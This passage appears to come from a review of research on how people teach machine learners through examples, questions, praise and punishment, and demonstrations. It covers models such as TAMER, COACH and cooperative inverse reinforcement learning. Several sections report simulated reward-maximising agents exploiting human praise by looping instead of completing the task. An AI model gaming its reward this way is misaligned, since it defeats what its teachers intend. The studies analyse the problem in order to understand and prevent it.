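Even on this simple task, only 12 of the 38 participants gave just the optimal pair. Eleven gave more examples than necessary, and 15 stopped before their examples had determined the threshold. Participants' comments to Suh and colleagues show that some misunderstood the learner. One added a lower price "to show you can go down", which the robot already knew. Others gave the lowest and highest acceptable prices, as if the robot were learning a range. When the target really was a range, from $1,260 to $1,360,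 12 of 37 people gave exactly the four examples needed and 22 stopped too early.

### Choosing examples to represent a category

Sometimes a teacher shows only members of a category and has to choose which ones represent the rest. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, gave 24 adults this task with three invented species. Each species varied smoothly from one extreme form to another, and participants chose one, two or three of its members to show to a trainee.

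When people could choose only one example, they picked the midpoint most often, in 26% of cases, and each of the two ends in 12.5%. With two examples, they most often chose both ends, and with three, both ends and the middle. They evidently chose the examples as a set, because they usually dropped the midpoint when they could choose a second example.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several rules for selecting examples, using image-recognition networks to measure how similar the creatures were. They illustrate the rules with mammals:

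- **Prototypicality** picks the members most similar to all the others, such as dogs and cats.
- **Diversity** picks members as different from each other as possible, such as whales and bats.
- **Joint representativeness** picks a set in which every member of the category resembles at least one of the examples, such as otters and elephants.

Joint representativeness, alone or combined with diversity, matched people's choices best. Prototypicality matched them poorly when people could choose more than one example, because it selects several near-duplicates from the middle. The experiment did not test whether anyone learned better from the examples people chose.

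Other kinds of concept may lead to other patterns. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) reports that people teaching more complex rules produced clusters of related examples.

### Asking before telling

A teacher can also ask what the learner already knows. The people who taught the physical Simon did this often, and questions made up nearly half the steps in the lessons that identified "house" exactly. Judging whether people ask too much requires comparing them with an optimal teacher that can also ask questions.

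*Modeling Intuitive Teaching as Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Osborn Popp and Gureckis, 2019) treats teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Other researchers had already used POMDPs to develop tutoring software, and this paper applied them to the way people teach. In a POMDP, a decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. In teaching, the hidden state is what the student knows, and the observations are the student's answers.

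In the main study of *Ask or Tell* (Osborn Popp and Gureckis, 2020), 50 people guided a computer student in building a tower from a red, a blue and a green block. The teachers could not see the student's blocks but knew they were in one of two equally likely arrangements. Teachers lost one point for each question or legal instruction, gained ten for a correct tower and lost ten for a wrong one.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the teacher does next. Suppose the goal is a tower with red on blue on green, and the student's blocks are either all on the table or arranged with blue on top of red. The instructions "move blue onto green" and "move red onto blue" will complete the tower in both cases, so asking which arrangement the student has would waste a point.

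The researchers chose ten rounds so that the best first action was a question in five of them and an instruction in the other five. They found the best actions with an algorithm that simulated a million possible continuations before each step. People started with a question in 82.6% of rounds. As a result, their average score was lower than the algorithm's in all ten rounds.

People did adjust their questions to the student. In a second experiment, one group taught a student that ignored one instruction in five, and they checked its progress throughout the round. Another group taught a student that answered one question in five falsely, and they often asked a second question before giving any instructions. But this second group also asked questions when the screen showed exactly how the blocks were arranged, even though their student always followed instructions correctly and they had nothing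 to learn by asking.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis suggest that people habitually establish what a partner knows before giving instructions, or that they dislike uncertainty in general. A question that looks useless may be worth asking a human student, who may have misunderstood something the teacher never thought of, but the computer student had no such unexpected misunderstandings.

### Is human teaching suited to human learners?

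Much of what looks inefficient in these experiments might be good teaching for a person. For example, Simon learned nothing from the second negative example, the pink triangle, after seeing the green one. Simon could consider only rules that require a particular value of a feature, so one negative example of the wrong colour was enough to show that colour mattered. A person might have concluded from the green triangle that any colour except green would do, and would then have learned from the pink one. Patil and colleagues' experiment with lines also showed that people can learn less from examples near a boundary than a learner with perfect memory would.

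The objection needs evidence from real learners, because almost any lesson would be the best one for some imaginable learner. *Teaching by Examples* (Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues, 1997) provides some. In four experiments with about 400 people, participants learned a category and then taught it to someone else. They largely agreed on the order of examples: several ideal members, then an ideal non-member, then borderline cases. In a further experiment with 60 people, learners did better with sequences like these than with sequences that concentrated on the category's borders or took its features one at a time. The feature-by-feature sequences resemble the way the optimal recipe for "house" tests the relevant features.

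Human teachers can even outperform a mathematical model designed to be helpful. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to convey three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all three. The model chose necklaces with few other interpretations. For the patterns 00, 100 and 101, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours, it favoured 1000000101, while people were more likely to make 0010010100, in which the three patterns follow one another from the left with no extra beads between them.

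When another 295 people tried to recover the patterns, they did best with the necklaces that people had made, although they didn't know who or what had made each one. The advantage of these necklaces was modest, and learners recovered only about one pattern in three overall. The model described the teachers' choices more accurately when Ham and colleagues added a preference for patterns that appear in order from the left. The teachers seem to have expected learners to read the necklace like a line of text, which the original model had left out.

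However, people also misjudge human learners. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, told 20 people that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on it, regardless of the other three blocks. Each of these teachers wrote a set of examples, and ten other people tried to learn the rule from it. The teachers gave about eight examples on average, more than the three required, and rated their confidence that a beginner would learn the rule at 6 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners could predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake.

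The examples worked well for a learner with few hypotheses. Aboody and colleagues calculated that the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers would have led a rational learner to the right rule if the learner considered only 30 rules, which covered single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or". With 120 rules, including some that mix "and" with "or", only five teachers' examples would have been enough. Some real learners considered even stranger rules, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters on them had to spell an English word.

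To test this explanation, the researchers gave the same examples to 200 new learners, but first showed them two other machines that also depended only on which blocks were present. This time 75% described the rule correctly, up from 52%, and the number who proposed the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7.

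## What do people mean by reward and punishment, and how should a learner read them?

People can often tell whether a learner is doing a task well even if they can't perform it themselves or think of good examples for it. Evaluative feedback, such as praise or a rating of a language model's answer, draws on this ability. It seems easy for a machine to use, because reinforcement learners already work with numerical rewards and an engineer can let a person supply the numbers.

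However, the person may not mean them as rewards. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) imagine a man called Allen whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen only wanted praise, he would have no reason to keep writing this way once the mentor stopped reading his work, just as an animal stops walking down a path that no longer leads to honey. We expect Allen to continue, because he learned something about good writing from the praise.

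### Two readings of praise

A learner that treats praise as a reward tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. It gives each action a value, usually written Q:

Q(state, action) = feedback now + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

As before, γ is the discount factor. In every state, this reward-maximiser takes the action with the highest Q. It will accept a scolding that leads to enough praise later.

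An action-signal learner treats praise as evidence that the action was right. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind and applies Bayes' rule:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | action, target) × P(target)

The learner then takes the action that is most likely to be right. Suppose it is at a junction with three exits, only one of which is right, and believes that the teacher praises nine out of ten right choices and one out of ten wrong ones. Praise for the first exit raises the probability that it is right from a third to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. More praise would make the learner more confident in that exit, but wouldn't give it a reason to return to the junction.

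The two learners behave the same way for a single decision, such as whether to press a lever, but they can differ when one action leads to another.

### A dog that walks in circles

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), designed a task that separates the two readings. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and should reach its house in the top right corner by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden, which it should avoid.

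The researchers showed 39 people every possible step, one at a time, with a different dog each time. People responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

Suppose a teacher praises every step that follows the path or leaves the garden, and scolds every step into or through the garden. The dog can then earn praise by going round in a circle:

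| Step | Result | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Follows the path | +0.5 |
| Up | Follows the path | +0.5 |
| Right | Follows the path | +0.5 |
| Down | Enters the garden | −0.5 |
| Down | Stays in the garden | −0.5 |
| Left | Leaves the garden and returns to the start | +0.5 |
| Total | | +1.0 |

If the dog gets a treat worth 1 for entering the house, walking there directly gives a total reward of 2.5. Going round once first raises the total to 3.5, and going round twice raises it to 4.5. A bigger treat for reaching the house wouldn't change this, because the dog could still collect it at the end.

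Discounting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. There is a shorter circle of four tiles, which starts halfway up the left side and earns three praises and one scolding. With γ = 0.9, one round is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.91

and going round for ever is worth 2.64. Walking straight home from the same tile is worth only 1.76, so a reward-maximiser never goes home.

An action-signal learner would go home after the same feedback. It takes the praise to mean that each step along the path is right and the scolding to mean that stepping into the garden is wrong, so it has no reason to enter the garden again.

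A teacher can praise progress without rewarding the learner for going in circles, as long as the learner loses at least as much reward on the way back as it earns on the way out. The reward changes that Rawat and Rust describe, which never alter the best policy, have this property. In the table, the learner earns 1.5 over the three steps out but loses only 0.5 over the three steps back. The teacher could fix this by scolding more harshly or by giving praise only when the learner reaches the house.

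Few people did this. The six-step circle produced a net reward under the feedback of 36 of the 39 participants, and the average total was +1.20. Participants also seem to have known that a dog would enjoy it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer report that includes this experiment, found that 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

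Only one person gave the kind of feedback that suits a reward-maximiser. Seventeen rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signal reading predicts. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, so a reward-maximiser could earn praise just by pacing back and forth. A simple action-signal learner couldn't learn which way to go from this feedback either. Ho and colleagues suggest these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

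The scale mixed physical feedback with praise, though a shock or a treat is arguably a real incentive and praise just a message. The 2019 paper tested the two kinds separately with 80 new participants. Half used only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the first group, 36 of the 40 people gave feedback that rewarded some circle, as did 35 of the 40 in the second.

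### Do teachers notice the problem?

A teacher who sees only isolated steps by different dogs has no history to respond to, so in a second experiment 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, and on the last day it walked the six-step circle. Feedback from 24 people still added up to a net reward for the circle, with an average total of +0.67.

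People had begun to praise the dog less as it improved. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with 41 people and let the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the circle. The average total fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. This weakens the case somewhat, since teachers who gradually reduce their praise for long enough may remove the circle without noticing. But neither dog had ever exploited its teacher's praise, so people had no particular reason to change their feedback.

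In a third set of experiments, each of 540 people trained a learner that actually responded to their feedback. Four of the six types of learner were reward-maximisers and two were action-signal learners. Nearly all the learners learned to stay on the path, but only the action-signal learners consistently went on to the house. The reward-maximisers exploited the praise for walking along the path.

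The reward-maximisers were teachable. All six types learned the route when Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher that rewarded only arriving home and punished steps backwards or into the garden. But human teachers did not reduce their praise for the learners that were exploiting it. In one version of the experiment, they gave slightly more to the reward-maximisers that could plan ahead, which were better at finding circles and worse at learning the task. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

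These experiments show how people teach, not how real dogs and children learn. Ho and colleagues think both can probably read feedback as communication, since people manage to train them. The two readings are also partly linked. Praise is a natural signal for "right" partly because it is pleasant, and a teacher who used shocks to mean "right" would confuse almost any learner.

### Which learner do people expect?

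If people teach one learner better than another, the first may simply be easier to teach. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, ruled this out in theory for a family of learners based on Q-learning, a common method that learns by trial and error. After every step, a Q-learner updates the value of the action it has just taken:

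new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (feedback + γ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts. With α = 0.9, the new value comes almost entirely from that experience.

Chuang and colleagues prove that an optimal teacher needs the same number of steps, on average, for every learner in the family, provided that they start with the same preferences. The proof compares two learners, A and B:

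1. A learner's choices depend only on how it ranks the actions in each state. The exact values don't matter.
2. Each piece of feedback changes the rank of only one action, the one just taken.
3. If the teacher can give a reward of any size, it can move that action to any rank.
4. Given the best lesson for A, the teacher can therefore choose rewards for B that produce the same ranks at every step.
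5. A and B then behave identically, apart from chance, and finish at the same time.

Any difference in how well people teach A and B should then come from the people. The learner they teach best is presumably the one closest to what they expect.

To measure this, the researchers used a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog starts next to the door and has to learn to walk right from every tile. A dog that goes straight home never visits the other three tiles, so the optimal teacher first lures it to the far left and then teaches it to come back, which takes 11 steps on average.

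The analysis included 749 people, who each trained three dogs for up to 40 steps per dog. Everyone could see the dog's current preferences on a "brain scanner". As they moved the feedback slider, about half also saw a preview of how the dog's preferences would change.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
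| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action-signal learner that adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action-signal learner that averages feedback | 27% | 26% |
| Optimal teacher | 100% | 100% |

People did best with the Q-learner that ignores the future (γ = 0), and worse as γ increased. Even successful lessons took between 21 and 25 steps on average. The preview shortened successful lessons slightly (from 22.3 steps to 20.9 for the learner with γ = 0, for example) but had no significant effect on how often people succeeded. With the preview, people knew exactly how their feedback would change the dog's preferences, but they evidently still didn't know which preferences to create first.

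The results for γ fit Ho and colleagues' findings well. A Q-learner with γ = 0 values each action only by the feedback that action received. It still treats the feedback as a reward, but it won't choose a punished action to earn praise later, so feedback can't lead it into a loop.

But the theorem doesn't quite show that people's expectations explain the whole difference, because it assumes that the teacher can give rewards of any size, while people's sliders ran from −1 to 1. Suppose the dog steps onto a tile where its best action has a value of 2. With γ = 0.9, it adds 1.8 to whatever feedback it gets for that step. The optimal teacher can discourage the step with a punishment of −3, but a person can give only −1, which leaves a total of +0.8. With γ = 0, the dog adds nothing, and the same punishment leaves a total of −1. So the slider may have made some of the learners harder for people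 to teach.

Chuang and colleagues also excluded 203 dogs that had learned in fewer than 11 steps, because their teachers had probably been lucky. But 11 steps is an average, and an optimal teacher will sometimes be lucky too, so this exclusion makes people look worse than they were. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept the quick successes in a version published under the same title, which covers 305 people, apparently the same ones who had seen the preview in 2020. Success rates were somewhat higher, from 56% for γ = 0 to 28% for γ = 0.9, and successful lessons took 17 to 19 steps.

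#### Does the learning rate matter?

The 2020 paper concludes that people prefer a learner with a high learning rate, but every Q-learner in the experiment had α = 0.9, so there was no lower rate to compare it with. In 2021, Chuang and colleagues instead stated that the learning rate does not affect what the dog learns from given feedback. They proved this for the action-signal learner and wrote that Q-learners behave similarly.

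A small calculation suggests that Q-learners don't. Suppose a dog with γ = 0 receives +1 for going left and later −0.5 for doing so again, while going right still has a value of zero. With α = 0.9, the value of going left rises to 0.9 and then falls to −0.36, so the dog now goes right. With α = 0.1, it rises to 0.1 and falls only to 0.04, so the dog still goes left. An optimal teacher can compensate with a larger punishment, but a person may not realise this is necessary.

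The same calculation helps explain why the action-signal learners did badly here after doing well in the garden. A learner that adds up its feedback has a total of +0.5 for going left, so it will also keep going left. In the 2021 analysis, people trained this learner successfully in 35% of cases, compared with 56% for the Q-learner with γ = 0. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to how slowly the action-signal learner revises a strong belief.

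The learner's ability to change its mind is unusually important in this task. The teacher may have to praise wrong steps to lure the dog away from the door, which Ho and colleagues' path never required. A learner that takes praise to mean "right" will then believe something false until the teacher corrects it.

### Algorithms that read feedback differently

Several algorithms try to interpret feedback as people mean it. The simplest keeps the idea of a reward but ignores the future. Knox and Stone's TAMER (2009), as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe it, works as follows:

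1. The learner acts and the person gives numerical feedback.
2. The learner treats the feedback as an example of how much this person rewards that action in that situation.
3. From all the examples so far, it builds a model that predicts the person's feedback for any action.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and repeats the process.

Since TAMER never adds up future rewards, it avoids the garden circle. The cost is that it learns nothing about where an action leads.

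Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each piece of feedback as a vote on whether an action is right. If a person's votes are correct with probability C, and the learner starts from even odds, then

P(the action is right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

where d is the number of times the person has praised the action minus the number of times the person has punished it. With C = 0.8, an action with two more praises than punishments is right with a probability of 94%. With C = 0.5, the person is voting at random and the probability remains 50%. The learner can then combine this probability with what it has learned from its own experience.

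#### Learning from silence

People often give no feedback, and both of these methods learn only from explicit praise or punishment. Loftin and colleagues' SABL (2015) also models how often a person gives praise and punishment, and can estimate these rates as it learns.

Suppose a trainer praises 90% of right actions but punishes only 20% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 10% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones. If the learner initially thought the action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence raises the probability that it was wrong to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If another trainer punishes 90% of wrong actions and praises only 20% of right ones, silence instead raises the probability that the action was right to 89%. A learner that ignores silence misses this information.

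#### The same action after different histories

TAMER, policy shaping and SABL all assume that the feedback for an action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

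The dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the alright route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave this feedback for its first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward this step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. A learner that judged the step's quality from the feedback alone would therefore reach opposite conclusions in different rows.

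#### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), takes this dependence into account. It interprets feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

advantage = (value of this action) − (average value of the learner's current behaviour)

Suppose a learner can choose between a poor action worth 1, a middling one worth 5 and a good one worth 8. The right feedback changes as the learner improves:

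| What the learner usually does | Average value | Feedback for the middling action | Feedback for the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the poor action | 1 | +4 | +7 |
| Middling and good equally often | 6.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Good nine times out of ten, otherwise middling | 7.7 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Always the good action | 8 | −3 | 0 |

The middling action first earns praise and later punishment, as it did in the experiment. Praise for the good action fades once the learner has adopted it. Jeon and colleagues' version of the Boltzmann model similarly treats praise as a sign that the behaviour was at least as good as the person expected.

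COACH doesn't estimate any rewards. Its policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each piece of feedback it changes them by

change in θ = α × feedback × (gradient of π) / π

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action just taken. The gradient is the direction in which θ must change to make that action more probable. Praise moves θ in this direction and punishment moves it in the opposite one. Dividing by π corrects for the fact that common actions receive feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better, which is the convergence in the algorithm's name.

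The experiment with the dog only partly supports this. When an alright dog takes the alright route again, its behaviour has not changed, so the advantage is zero. People still punished it, at least as severely as they punished a good dog for getting worse. They may have been comparing the dog with what they thought it should have learned by then. The results show that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the formula for the advantage only approximates how.

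People who receive feedback also take the teacher's expectations into account. Ho and colleagues discuss studies in which praise had the expected effect when learners thought the teacher didn't know their ability, but when they thought the teacher did, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one.

#### Testing COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and made a new decision every 33 milliseconds. The trainer pressed buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours tested, such as following a pink ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones.

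TAMER tended to unlearn behavior it had been taught. In a simplified example, the trainer rewards a robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, so TAMER predicts a reward of 10 for staying. It predicts 6 for driving forward when the robot sees a cylinder. When both objects are present, the robot correctly stays still and the trainer gives it a single +1. Because 1 is less than 10, TAMER lowers its estimate for staying. If the estimate falls below 6, the robot drives forward, so the praise has stopped the behavior it was meant to reinforce. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

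The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately reduced praise over time and varied its strength. COACH was designed for this kind of feedback, so the comparison shows what the algorithm can do with suitable feedback, but not whether an untrained person would achieve the same.

### Feedback that comes late, early or not at all

Even feedback with a clear meaning may not refer to the action just before it. People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and in that time the wheeled robot makes six to 24 decisions. TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over the decisions from this period. COACH assigns it to the decision made six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to those before it. For a reward of +1, the strength falls by 5% per step, so a decision 20 steps further back receives about a third as much credit. For +4, it falls by only 0.01% per step, which lets the trainer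 reward a long sequence as a whole.

Feedback can also be about future actions. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) examined whether the rewards people give a simulated robot are compatible with standard reinforcement learning, and found that people also used rewards to guide what the robot would do next. If a person praises a robot for looking at the right cup, hoping the robot will pick it up, a learner that applies feedback only to past actions will conclude that looking at the cup was the goal.

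Feedback weakens over a longer lesson. In Ho and colleagues' 2019 experiment with seven perfect days, praise for right steps kept falling but was still around 0.4 on the twelfth day. Praise may taper because the trainer is tired, wants the learner to manage alone, or is judging each action against a rising standard, as COACH assumes. In each case, a reward-maximiser or TAMER would lower its estimate of the action's value.

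#### What people would do without a reward button

All of these experiments gave people a scale or a few buttons, so they could express everything they wanted only as a score. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, removed this restriction. In their study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. They saw each robot early, midway and late in its training, and each time described in their own words how they would help it. From these 204 responses, the researchers identified five kinds of signal:

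- **Evaluative feedback:** "give positive feedback when the robot orients towards the mess".
- **Corrective advice:** slow the arm down, or stop moving it sideways.
- **Demonstration:** show or describe the exact movement that the robot should make.
- **Information:** give the robot a map of the dirt and the furniture.
- **Withholding:** deliberately leave the robot alone.

Some people instead suggested changing the robot, by adding a gripper or better sensors, or changing the task, by removing some of the vases that the cleaning robot kept breaking. The paper combines triggers (people's reasons for intervening), objectives, signals and strategies in a framework called TOSS.

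Nobody in this study taught a robot, and asking people how they would help probably encouraged them to suggest advice. One researcher did most of the coding, although colleagues reviewed it. The results show which ways of teaching people think of, but not how often they would use each signal with a robot that responded to them.

They do support some of the earlier findings. Hilpert and colleagues found that people judged the robot partly by what the task required and partly by its past or expected performance, which fits MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. The participants' evaluative feedback and advice also concerned both past and future behaviour.

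The responses show that silence is harder to interpret than SABL's model suggests. Some people would have stopped intervening because the robot had mastered the task. Others wanted it to explore by itself, and one had "reached the end of my wisdom". A learner that has come to treat silence as approval would be right about the first group but would misread the person who had run out of ideas.

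## Should a learner assume that a person is trying to teach it?

People use praise and scolding to communicate, and they may choose examples and demonstrations for the same purpose. A learner that assumes this can learn from what a person shows and from what the person could have shown but didn't. If the person was only doing the task, the learner can infer much less from what they left out.

### How teacher and learner can reason about each other

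Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe what happens when both sides expect the other to cooperate. The teacher prefers data that would lead the learner to the truth:

P_teacher(data | target) ∝ P_learner(target | data)^α

The exponent α sets how strong this preference is. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the data that fit the target, and as α grows the teacher settles on the most convincing data. The learner then applies Bayes' rule with this teacher as its teacher model:

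P_learner(target | data) ∝ P_teacher(data | target) × P(target)

Each formula depends on the other. To solve them, we can start with a teacher who isn't trying to help and work out what a learner would conclude from that teacher's data. We then work out which data a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat both steps until the answers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues stress that people could arrive at the same answer without going through these steps in their heads.

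The example of the pavement and the grass is small enough to calculate. With a literal teacher, a walk on the pavement lowered the robot's belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A walk on the grass would have raised it to 1, because nobody in the example uses forbidden grass. A teacher with α = 1 who wants to convey "allowed" chooses between these walks in the ratio 1/3 to 1, and so walks on the grass three times out of four. Continuing in this way gives:

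| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that the teacher uses allowed grass | Robot's belief that grass is allowed, after a walk on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal teacher) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/9 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

Eventually, the teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed, and the robot treats a walk on the pavement as proof that grass is forbidden. A teacher with a very large α reaches this point in one round.

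*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) calls this process cooperative inference and measures its success by the average probability that the learner infers the target the teacher meant. In the pavement example, this probability is 2/3 when the teacher is literal and the robot expects a literal teacher, and it is 1 at the end of the process. The teacher and learner don't have to agree in advance on a secret code, which Goldman and Kearns worried they might use, because each can work out the other's choices. They do have to start from the same assumptions and reason equally far.

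#### Do people reason this way?

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a learner must find a hidden rectangle on a board from points labelled "inside" or "outside". In one part, 18 students each chose pairs of points to teach 30 rectangles. After correction for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were near the edge. These teachers marked the boundary immediately, unlike the people who taught a robot which objects are graspable. That fits Khan and colleagues' explanation, since everyone knew that the target was a rectangle and there were no irrelevant features to rule out.

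Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw it with those points near its corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. A learner that assumes it is being taught needs much less data. Without any assumption about the teacher, it needs six well-placed points to be certain of the rectangle.

A second experiment tested what happens when the assumption is false. Its 84 participants saw three lines from a category and rated whether other lines belonged to it. Some saw lines that an earlier participant had picked for teaching, often a short, a medium and a long one, while others saw random lines. Independently of this, the researchers told half of the participants that a teacher had chosen the lines and the other half that the lines were random.

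People who believed a teacher had picked the lines they saw drew narrower categories. The narrowest came from people who believed this but had seen random lines. Random lines tend to cover less of the category's range than lines a teacher picks, and these learners apparently took the narrow range to be deliberate.

### Showing and doing

A demonstration can also both accomplish a task and teach something. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of a cook who washes their hands thoroughly, in full view, to show a beginner that raw chicken must not touch other food.

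Their model has three steps:

1. **Doing:** someone who is just performing the task follows the Boltzmann-rational model, so better actions are more likely.
2. **Observing:** an observer who expects this uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the person's path.
3. **Showing:** a demonstrator chooses paths in proportion to the probability that this observer would give to the true reward, raised to the power α.

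This predicts that showing and doing will look different even when both reach the goal. Suppose the goal is up and to the right, and another possible goal is in the lower right corner. Going right first and then up is just as short as going up first, but for several steps it looks like a walk to the other goal, so someone who is showing should go up first.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people take different paths when showing someone a goal than when just trying to reach it. They had 59 people move through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other half earned one if a partner could work out the goal from their path. On the two goals for which the model predicted a difference, people showing the goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to reach it. They also swerved more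 often on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

A second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took an efficient route. People demonstrating it visited more kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and walked back and forth over safe tiles. They revisited a tile 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. Safe tiles had no penalty, and both groups earned about the same number of points.

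Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. It recovered the reward better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. A literal learner can therefore benefit from teaching even if it doesn't account for the teaching. Ho and colleagues left open whether a learner that assumes it is being taught would do better still.

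### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to expect that a learner will do better if it assumes a person is trying to teach it. The paper describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the function and the person has a reason to teach it, although the rules don't mention teaching or learning. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

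One of their examples shows why a good teacher may perform the task slightly badly. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A robot that expects the person to do what is best at that moment will respond as follows:

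| The person makes | Reward for these items | The robot infers | The robot makes | Reward for the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers whose algorithms assume expert demonstrations should expect experienced users to stop giving them.

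They also simulated a robot that learned from one walk through a grid and then had to act alone. Both demonstrators were algorithms. The expert walked straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive one also visited other good places, so the robot learned more about the whole grid. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, instructive demonstrations led to better results on every measure.

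#### How much reasoning does the robot need?

Computing the best pair of strategies is difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant, including the reward. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. In the solutions it produced for larger problems, the person taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the person's reward rose.

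*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) limits the reasoning to four steps: a person works alone, a naive robot learns from that person, a pedagogic person anticipates the naive robot, and a pragmatic robot interprets the pedagogic person. For the class of problems the paper considers, these steps are enough to reach an optimal equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy.

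These results describe the best two players can do if their strategies fit together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the agreed strategy. A robot that expects the optimal human player may instead meet someone who isn't trying to teach it.

### Which mistake costs more?

Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know what kind of person it is watching. They compare four players:

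- **H₀**, the literal person, just does the task.
- **R₀**, the literal robot, responds as well as possible to H₀.
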